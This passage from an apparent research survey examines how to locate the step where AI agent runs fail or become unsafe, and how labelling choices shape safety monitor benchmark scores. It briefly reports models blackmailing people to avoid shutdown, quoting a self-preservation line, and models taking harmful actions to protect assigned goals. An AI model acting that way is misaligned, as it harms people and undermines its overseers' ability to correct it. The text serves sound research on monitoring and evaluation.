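In run A, the chance of success falls by 0.45 at step 3, which is 75% of the total loss. Suppose that at step 3 the agent misidentified which file contained the bug, and a test failed at step 6. The failed test is the first visible symptom, but the cause is at step 3, since the chance of success doesn't change at step 6.

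The decisive step in run B is also step 3, but the drop there is only 0.12, or 20% of the loss, so a label at step 3 explains little of this failure, though it explains most of the one in run A. The drops at steps 1 and 5 are nearly as large, at 0.10 each. If these rates were exact, the point of no return would be step 3 in run A and step 5 in run B.

Real estimates are much noisier. With eight continuations at each of two steps, a difference of 0.25 can easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues therefore start with eight continuations at every fifth or tenth step, search between those steps for large drops, and raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop. They used about 331 continuations per failed run, including 55 to test steps that language models had marked.

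### Where the model labels fell

The agent in the main experiment used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. It made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks on which the agent had succeeded two to six times, because no step can lower the chance of success on a task the agent always fails. The final set had 47 failed runs.

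The language models GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 acted as judges. They had to find the earliest thought or action that contributed to the failure and was wrong given the evidence available at the time. They marked a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Position of the judge's label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step, or in the short range containing it | 7 |
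| After the decisive step, but no later than the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

At 107 of the 162 labels, or 66%, the measured chance of success did not drop. The judges also rarely marked the first visible symptom. Of the 138 labels on runs with an error message or failed test after the agent's first edit, only 3 were within one step of the first such signal, and 17 were within one step of the decisive step.

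In one run, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, where it read the right part of the code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. After step 6, where it searched a different part of the code because it had decided that the spacing must be handled there, none of 32 succeeded. Three judges instead marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

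The search at step 6 changed nothing, and a reader could reasonably not consider it a mistake. The judges had to find a faulty thought or action, while the reruns show where the agent's prospects got worse. A judge can therefore be correct to label a step as faulty even if the agent's prospects didn't get worse there.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found similar early causes using AI-assisted annotation, without rerunning the agents. Across 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, faults often entered before the step that human annotators had labeled decisive.

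### How precise the reruns are

The reruns don't locate the decisive step very precisely. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the right step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. A perfect annotator would therefore match the estimated step on about 28% of the 162 labels, or about 45. The judges matched it on seven, so the imprecision can't explain most of the gap.

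Small drops are also easy to miss. With 16 continuations on each side of a label, the reruns would miss a real fall in the success rate from 0.4 to 0.3 about a third of the time, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 only about one time in twenty. "Success did not drop" therefore means only that the reruns found no drop, which rules out most large losses but not small ones.

In six of the 47 runs, the estimated chance of success was at most about one in eight from the start, so no step could lower it much. The judges placed 19 labels on those runs. Even if none of those 19 coincided with a drop, 62% of the labels on the other runs would still not coincide with one.

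The gradual failures, called erosion, made up 30 of the 47 runs and are a bigger problem for the idea of a single decisive step. Shen and colleagues argue that the point of no return is more reliable because it depends on a confidence limit, but it can also be wrong. In one run they place it at step 76, yet the fitted curve still falls by about 0.21 at step 98, which should be impossible if the chance had stayed at or below 0.15.

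Shen and colleagues also tested whether the steps were useful for deciding when to restart a failing agent. They calculated from the curves that restarting where a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. Part of that loss came from false alarms, since both GPT-6 judges found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. The comparison favours the measured points because it assumes that restarting at them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. But when they restarted the agent 240 times at those points, it succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for carrying on.

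### What one human annotator can show

One person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same 40 from the same pages, which did not show the outcome. The person found a mistake in 23 failed runs and one successful run. Claude found a mistake in 19 failed runs and no successful ones.

The two gave the same answer on 15 of the 30 failed runs. In six of these, both answered "no mistake". In the other nine, they named the same step, out of 18 runs where both named a step. Seven of those nine steps come after the decisive step, and three of the seven also come after the point of no return, so their agreement was a poor guide to where the run went wrong.

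Reruns could test ten of the human's 23 labels, and success did not drop at five of those ten (95% interval 24% to 76%). The ten are also not a random sample, because Shen and colleagues scheduled extra reruns only around the judges' labels. They appear to be nine steps that a judge had also marked and one that was itself the decisive step, so the reruns tested almost none of the labels that only the human chose.

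With only one annotator, it is also impossible to measure how often people agree. A second engineer might have marked different steps, and some of those might have matched the drops better. The result is a reason to test human labels by rerunning agents, but it is weak evidence of how good human labels are in general.

### The agent, its budget and its environment

Prefix values measure each step against the same agent's usual behaviour. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction in 95% of its runs and always fails when it does. Its chance of success just before the misreading is at most 5%, so the misreading lowers that chance by at most 5 percentage points, even if correcting that one step would save the run.

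Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show that such steps exist. They studied an agent's failures at handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated shop's back office. They chose 62 failed runs in which the agent seldom recovered by itself. When they restarted the agent at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. By Shen and colleagues' standard, a task with so low a chance of success at the start is already lost.

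A model then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at a step of its choice. Canale and Soulis applied the replacement, let the original agent continue from there five times, and compared the results with a placebo in which the agent repeated its original action. With the best of 13 models, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, compared with 4.5% for the placebo.

Agreement between models helped somewhat in finding those steps. Proposals at the step most other models chose raised success by 48.1 percentage points, compared with 30.5 at other steps. But GPT-6 Astra, which chose the common step most often, ranked only eighth at repairing runs, though the differences between the 13 models were too small to support a firm ranking.

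The step budget also affects which step appears decisive. Shen and colleagues reran ten failed runs with the full 100 steps available from every restart, and the decisive step moved later in four of them. In two, it moved to the last step, so the agent had been running out of steps rather than making an unrecoverable mistake. When they repeated the whole study with a weaker agent, success again did not drop at 63% of the judges' labels, but 58% of that agent's continuations ran out of steps, which makes its points of no return hard to interpret.

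Rerunning the agent is also limited by the need to replay a run exactly. Of 94 runs, 24 could not be reproduced, mostly because a command printed something unpredictable, such as a random identifier. This is a mild problem for coding agents in a closed environment. An agent that emails people or browses live websites would need a simulated environment, since nobody can undo the effect of an email on someone who has read it.

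### Breaking a rule without changing the chance of success

Even knowing an agent's exact chance of success at each step would miss many safety violations, because an agent can complete its task while breaking a rule. For example, if a coding agent copies a customer database into a public folder while fixing a bug, its chance of fixing the bug is the same before and after the copy.

One remedy is to estimate the chance of harm instead:

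*R*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(harm occurs by the end of the run | *h*ₜ).

In the invented trace with the two Danas, let harm mean that customer records reach an outsider, and suppose reruns gave these values:

| After step | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The chance of harm rises most at step 3, where the agent decides to send the whole file. The email at step 7 adds only 0.05, although it is the action that breaks the rule against sending records outside the company. If the agent had a fixed habit of sending whole files, the chance of harm would be 1 from the start and no step would raise it, but the agent would still break the rule at step 7.

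Experiments with language models show the same pattern. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts between its goal and avoiding harm. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the researchers inserted a harmful choice into its response, and 3.4% after they inserted the other choice. Nearly all the risk was present once the harmful choice was in the response, before any action did harm.

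Harm curves could therefore help check a signal step, which is meant to show that danger is coming, but they cannot replace the label for a boundary step, which depends on what the rule forbids. The first hazard step, as Lin and colleagues define it, needs a simpler test, which is to run the proposed action in a safe copy of the environment and see whether it creates the hazard. Someone must still decide what counts as a hazard.

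### What it would take to measure the chance of harm

This method first needs an automatic test for harm to replace the software tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of training computer-using agents, checks for a forbidden event after every action. The check has to record when the event happened, since a restart after a leak can't be used to estimate how likely the leak was. It also helps to have a separate figure for each kind of harm, because a single overall figure could hide a step that moves the risk from one customer to another. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar problem with averages, where an action can be better on average and still leave many individuals worse off.

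Measuring rare harms would take many reruns. Reliably telling a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance takes roughly 760 reruns at each of the two steps, more than twice as many as Shen and colleagues used for an entire run.

Testing the last preventable step, one of the labels from Gu and colleagues, needs a different experiment, in which the researcher intervenes at successive points to find when it is too late to prevent the harm. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, offers a template. It branches from a recorded prefix, replaces the agent's action with something like a request for approval, and records whether the run ends safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a similar method, triggering a stop from many simulated positions to estimate the chance that the robot stops safely.

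No published study appears to have measured the chance of harm after each step of an agent's run and compared the result with human labels, though some come close. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) estimates the probability that a run is safe, but only from the start of the run. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran agents from saved states and predicted the overall rate of harm under new safety checks to within 0.015, but they gave no value for each step.

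*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this kind of check, though it examines sentences of reasoning instead of agent steps. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail, regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence, and had another model classify the outcomes. Because models often repeat an idea after it is removed, they also measured the effect of keeping the idea out of the rest of the response.

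Sentences that formed a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost no effect. An annotator looking for the first sign of danger might well mark the remark about survival anyway, and could be right that it is alarming.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) estimated the chance that an agent's step would lead to a violation, without rerunning the agent. They sorted the steps of 357 runs into risk levels, mostly by fixed rules and otherwise by a language model, and counted how often each level led to a violation. In research and communication tasks, an agent at even a "mild" risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

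A monitor can use these figures to tell when trouble is likely, but they are a weak test of a step label. The rules depended on which tools and files the agent used, not on what its emails contained, so sending a properly anonymised summary could count as a leak. All 100 research and communication runs counted as violations, so the counts for those runs can show how soon a violation tends to come, but not which step made it likely.

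## How step labels affect benchmark scores

Suppose a monitor reads the invented trace with the two Danas and raises its first alarm at step 4, where the agent picks a recipient without checking. Careful annotators could place the onset at step 3, 5 or 7, so the same alarm could be one step late, one step early or three steps early. Its score also depends on how the benchmark compares the alarm with the label.

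### One alarm under several scoring rules

Exact match gives credit only when the monitor names the labelled step. A tolerance window also accepts steps close to it. An early-intervention rule, like the one Lin and colleagues use, gives credit if the first alarm comes before the onset.

The schedule that Gu and colleagues use to train StepSafe is more detailed. At each step the monitor can let the agent continue, ask a clarifying question or stop the agent. The reward depends on where the step falls relative to the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step:

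| Position of the step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with a later chance to prevent the harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The next table shows scores for the alarm at step 4. The schedule uses the annotator's onset as the boundary and step 7 as the last preventable step. The signal is step 3 in every row except the last, where the annotator gives no weight to the agent's plan and sees no warning before the onset.

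| Rule | Onset at 3 | Onset at 5 | Onset at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Within three steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule, monitor stops the agent | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Schedule, monitor asks a question | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Schedule, no signal before the onset | +1 (stop) or −0.5 (ask) | −1 | −1 |

Under the schedule, the same alarm can score anywhere from −1 to +1. Asking a question is the best response before the agent crosses the boundary, but a poor one afterward.

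The reward used in training also changes how the monitor behaves. Gu and colleagues compared the schedule with a simpler reward that treats asking and stopping alike. Youden's J, the share of unsafe traces caught minus the share of safe traces wrongly flagged, was 41.2 with the schedule and 41.0 with the simpler reward. But the monitor first stopped the agent exactly at the boundary in 30.7% of unsafe traces with the schedule, compared with 26.5% with the simpler reward. In another test, they raised the reward for letting harmless steps through from 1 to 1.25. The share of safe traces the monitor left alone rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, but the share of unsafe traces in which it failed to act in time also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%.

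Some benchmarks score every step as safe or unsafe but do not score timing. A monitor that catches nothing can then have high accuracy, because most steps are safe. In a 24-step trace with one unsafe step, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 23 steps, or 96%. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the text-moderation model Qwen3Guard flagged essentially none of the unsafe tool calls in one benchmark, yet its accuracy was about 71%.

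### Tolerance windows

Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct in HINTBench, their benchmark of safety failures that arise without an attacker, if it is within three steps of the labelled step. The average trace has 24 steps. In a trace of that length, a guess of step 12 is correct if the label is anywhere from step 9 to step 15. If labels are spread evenly across the trace, guessing step 12 without reading it is right 29% of the time (7 of 24 steps), compared with 4% under exact match.

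A model can name several steps in HINTBench, which makes blind guessing more effective. Wang and colleagues score the answers with localization F1, which ignores the type of failure:

F1 = 2 × matches / (steps named + steps labelled).

A program could name steps 4, 11 and 18 in every 24-step trace without reading it. If a guess can match a risky step up to three steps away, these guesses cover steps 1 to 21. With two risky steps at random positions in each trace, and each guess matching at most one of them, the program would average 1.52 matches per trace. Its F1 would be 2 × 1.52 / (3 + 2), or 61%, compared with 10% under exact match.

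Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best listed model on HINTBench's coarse task, had a localization F1 of 59.35. The invented 61% suggests that this score is less impressive than it looks, although it is not HINTBench's chance level, because the real traces vary in length and the risky steps are not spread at random. Three people who had trained on the guideline with the annotators, but did not see the labels, scored 89.63 on average, far above what guessing is likely to give.

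A larger thinking budget barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 60.10, while its score for telling unsafe traces from safe ones fell slightly. The model dates from February 2026, and the comparison does not include later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A tolerance window can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding the decisive error in Who&When, the collection of failed task runs with human labels. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 14.7% of runs and came within three steps in 72.8%. Their own method, DeFA, maps how each step depends on earlier ones and then traces how mistakes spread. It found the exact step far more often, in 48.9% of runs, but came within three steps slightly less often, in 69.0%.

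Most of these logs have only five to ten entries, too few for a three-step tolerance to be very informative. A guess at the fifth entry of a ten-entry log counts as correct for seven of the ten possible positions, and a guess at the middle of a seven-entry log always counts as correct. *StepFinder* (2026) also found that accuracy rises quickly with tolerance on these short logs. Zhang and colleagues, who created the dataset, left the short logs out of their own tolerance test for this reason. The ranking still changed with tolerance on the longer logs, where reading one step at a time was more accurate within one step (14.66% against 12.07%) but reading the whole log was more accurate within three (30.17% against 18.10%).

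A tolerance window accepts any answer within a set number of steps of the labeled one. It treats early and late answers alike, although a late alarm may be useless for monitoring. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 looked for planted mistakes in 30-step traces of failed tasks and found the exact step in 58.8% and 57.2% of traces, respectively. Most of their wrong answers came after the mistake, by a median of eight steps. A tolerance of three steps would count most of these late answers as wrong. A tolerance of eight would accept at least half of them, but it would also accept a guess at the middle of the trace, made without reading it, for 17 of the 30 possible positions of the mistake.

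### Whole traces and prefixes

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise an unsafe run before seeing how it continued. They cut each of 400 unsafe traces just after its first risky action and mixed these prefixes with 400 from safe traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best detection score on whole traces, 80.34, but scored 64.35 on the prefixes, where GPT-5.5 did best with 64.43.

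These scores average the F1 for safe traces and the F1 for unsafe ones. They are not quite comparable between the two tests, because the whole-trace test had 136 safe traces and 400 unsafe ones, while the prefix test had 400 of each. However, the underlying counts can be calculated from the published results. On whole traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 350 of the 400 unsafe runs (88%) and wrongly flagged 33 of the 136 safe ones (24%). On prefixes, it caught far fewer unsafe runs, about 161 of 400 (40%), but also wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, 26 of 400 (7%).

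Some of this drop would also occur with a live monitor, since a prefix leaves out the consequences of the first risky action and any later failures. The unsafe traces contain more than two risky steps on average. But the drop also depends on where the label is placed. If an annotator marks the first risky action one step too early, the prefix ends before anything has gone wrong. A model that calls this prefix safe is right, but the benchmark counts a miss. A label that is too late makes the test easier, because the prefix includes the violation and some of what followed.

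### Credit for early alarms

A monitor can act before nearly every hazard by raising alarms at random. If it fires with probability one half at each step, the chance that it has fired by step 5 is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.97.

A monitor that flags each step independently with 50% probability would raise an alarm before a hazard at step 5 in 94% of runs, but it would also interrupt 99.6% of safe eight-step runs. A benchmark that rewards early alarms therefore also needs to penalize false ones.

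Real monitors show the same trade-off. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of DreamGuard's training, the share of unsafe traces in which it acted before the hazard rose from 34.8% to 63.0% on the ASSE-Security benchmark, but the share of safe traces it interrupted rose from 9.8% to 92.0%. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the monitors AgentDoG and ShieldAgent had the lowest rates of failing to act in time, at 8.2% and 4.7% of unsafe traces. But they left only 41.3% and 34.7% of safe traces alone, so they scored 34.8 and 30.8 on Youden's J, compared with 53.0 for the smaller version of StepSafe. The index weights missed violations and false alarms equally, which may not suit a company that is much more concerned about leaks than delays.

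### DreamGuard and the position of the hazard

On SafetyDrift, a dataset by Dhodapkar and Pishori, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of unsafe traces and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues had trained the monitor on other traces from the same dataset. On ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first hazard step in 34.8% of unsafe traces.

The SafetyDrift result is also based on few traces. Its percentages are consistent with 26 successes in 27 unsafe traces, which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 99%. Two other monitors, GuardAgent and TRACES, each scored 87.1%. That matches 27 of 31 traces, but no whole number of successes out of 27 gives that score, so the monitors may not have been tested on exactly the same traces.

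On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard. If annotators had marked the first sign of danger instead of the first concrete hazard, some of those interventions would have come at or after the labeled step and received no credit. If they had marked the completed harm, the average lead would have been longer. Lin and colleagues checked SafetyDrift's own step labels and kept them. SafetyDrift's rules base the risk level largely on the tools and files an agent uses, so the average lead partly measures how well DreamGuard anticipates those rules.

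Blocking the hazardous action itself earns no credit under this measure. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, DreamGuard lets an agent inspect a system it has to patch and intervenes only at the first hazard step.

Small errors in the label matter more on ASSE-Security. Lin and colleagues report an average lead of 0.61 steps, but they define it over early interventions only, so it should be at least one step. If they counted all other unsafe traces as zero, the early interventions came an average of about 1.75 steps before the labeled step. In that case, at least a quarter of them came just one step before it and would become failures if the label moved one step earlier.

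A separate audit by Lin and colleagues partly shows how often people would move the label. Two people reviewed GPT-5.1's suggested labels and chose the same step in 79.6% of ASSE-Security traces, 84.9% of Agent Security Bench traces and 88.1% of traces from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. They were within one step of each other in 89.6% to 95.1% of traces. This is good agreement for safety labels, though the model's suggestions may have raised it. After settling disagreements, the team changed 4.8% to 8.9% of the labels.

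### StepSafe and timing labels from a model

Gu and colleagues score timing by comparing the monitor's first intervention with the harm step, giving credit if the intervention comes at or before that step. They argue that an irreversible action fixes the harm step, whereas the moment when the evidence becomes sufficient is a matter of opinion.

On 1,260 unsafe traces, the larger version of StepSafe first intervened exactly at the harm step in 29.3%, earlier in about 60%, and too late or not at all in 10.9%. SafePred, the next-best open-source monitor on the first measure, intervened exactly at the harm step in 22.1%. Intervening at that step lets the agent do as much harmless work as possible, but if the label is one step late, so is the intervention.

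GPT-5.6 Luna placed the harm steps, and Gu and colleagues report no human check of its placements. They compared the share of unsafe traces that each monitor flagged at any point with the share it flagged in time. The two shares differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the 14 monitors, and the monitors ranked almost the same on both. Qwen3Guard, one of the two exceptions, flagged 43.7% of unsafe traces but only 24.4% in time.

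This comparison could reveal labels that are too early, because correct alarms would then count as late, but it can't reveal labels that are too late. If GPT-5.6 Luna had placed every harm step at the end of the trace, every alarm would count as timely and the two shares would match. For a useful human check, two people could mark the harm step in only a few hundred traces without seeing the model's answer.

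GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the monitors tested, which could have given it an advantage. Its results show little sign of one, since it failed to act in time on 21.0% of unsafe traces, compared with 18.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing agents, avoided the problem in a test of whether agents had unnecessary permissions. A permission counted as unnecessary only if two models agreed. Either of them, as the judge, would have found every such permission by construction, so the benchmark used a different model.

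### What wrong labels do to a score

If 80% of the labels in a benchmark are right, a perfect monitor scores about 80% on exact match. Ignoring chance matches with wrong labels, a monitor that finds the true step 90% of the time would score about 72%, and one that finds it 70% of the time would score about 56%. The label errors shrink the gap between these two monitors from 20 points to 16.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. A monitor that copies the labeller's mistakes could score 100%, above the 80% that a perfect monitor would score. This is the main danger of training and testing a monitor on labels from the same model, and averaging over more traces would not remove it.

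When a benchmark rewards early action, it matters whether wrong labels are too early or too late. Suppose the benchmark accepts alarms at or before the labelled step, and 80% of labels are right, 10% are one step too early and 10% are one step too late. A monitor that always raises its alarm at the true first unsafe step scores 90%, because the early labels make it look late. A monitor that always raises its alarm three steps sooner scores 100%. The label errors therefore give the higher score to the monitor that interrupts harmless work. Accepting alarms up to one step after the label would raise the first monitor's score to 100%, but it would also raise the score of a monitor that is always one step too late from 10% to 90%.

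### Accuracy on Who&When since 2025

Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025. Their best method, in which GPT-4o read each log one step at a time, found the human-labelled step in 14.2% of cases. This figure is the simple average of four results, for short and long logs, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task. Counting each log equally and using only the results without the correct answer gives about 13%.

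Deng and colleagues surpassed that result in October 2026, reporting 52.7% with the model GLM-5.2 without giving it the correct answer. The gain comes partly from better methods and partly from newer models, with which reading one step at a time now finds the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2% of runs.

Long logs remain much harder than short ones. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores with Claude Opus 5 of 55.2% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones, or about 47% overall. Zhao and colleagues used only the short logs, and the best method they scored found the step in 45.2% of them.

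It is easier to identify the agent responsible for a failure than the step where the failure occurred. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o was given the long logs in full and identified the right agent in 59.8% of them, but the right step in only 6.9%. A benchmark that scored only the agent would mark many answers correct even though they identified the wrong step.

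These scores should be compared with those of simple guesses. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always choosing the first step scores 15.9% on the short logs (95% interval 9.5% to 22.2%), and always choosing the last scores 12.1% on the long ones (3.4% to 20.7%). In 2025, the best single method with GPT-4o scored 8.8% on the long logs, and a combination of two methods scored 12.3%. Zhang and colleagues estimated that random guessing scores 19.1% on the short logs, but the later study put it at 12.0%. When GPT-4o was not given the correct answer, it scored between 13.5% and 16.6% on those logs, which is between the two estimates of chance.

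Simple guesses do far better on *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI systems doing scientific work, where 68.1% of first errors occur at the first tool call. A program that always chose that step would score 68.1%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. These first errors are errors of reasoning, not safety violations. The pattern may partly reflect how the researchers set up the agents, since the agents' first real action is usually a tool call.

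Scores are also much higher when researchers plant the errors. For Who&When Pro, a later benchmark of failed tasks, researchers inserted an error into each successful run and kept the trace only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once, found the exact step in 17.9% of the original Who&When runs and 69.7% of a sample from Pro. With DeFA, it reached 80.3% on the Pro sample.

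Planted errors may be easier to notice, and their labels are probably more reliable. Separating these two effects would require a second group of people to label the original runs again. Chen and colleagues judged that the logs left the source of the failure unclear in at least 21% of those runs. If about 80% of the original labels are right, and DeFA's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', its score of 52.7% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 66%.
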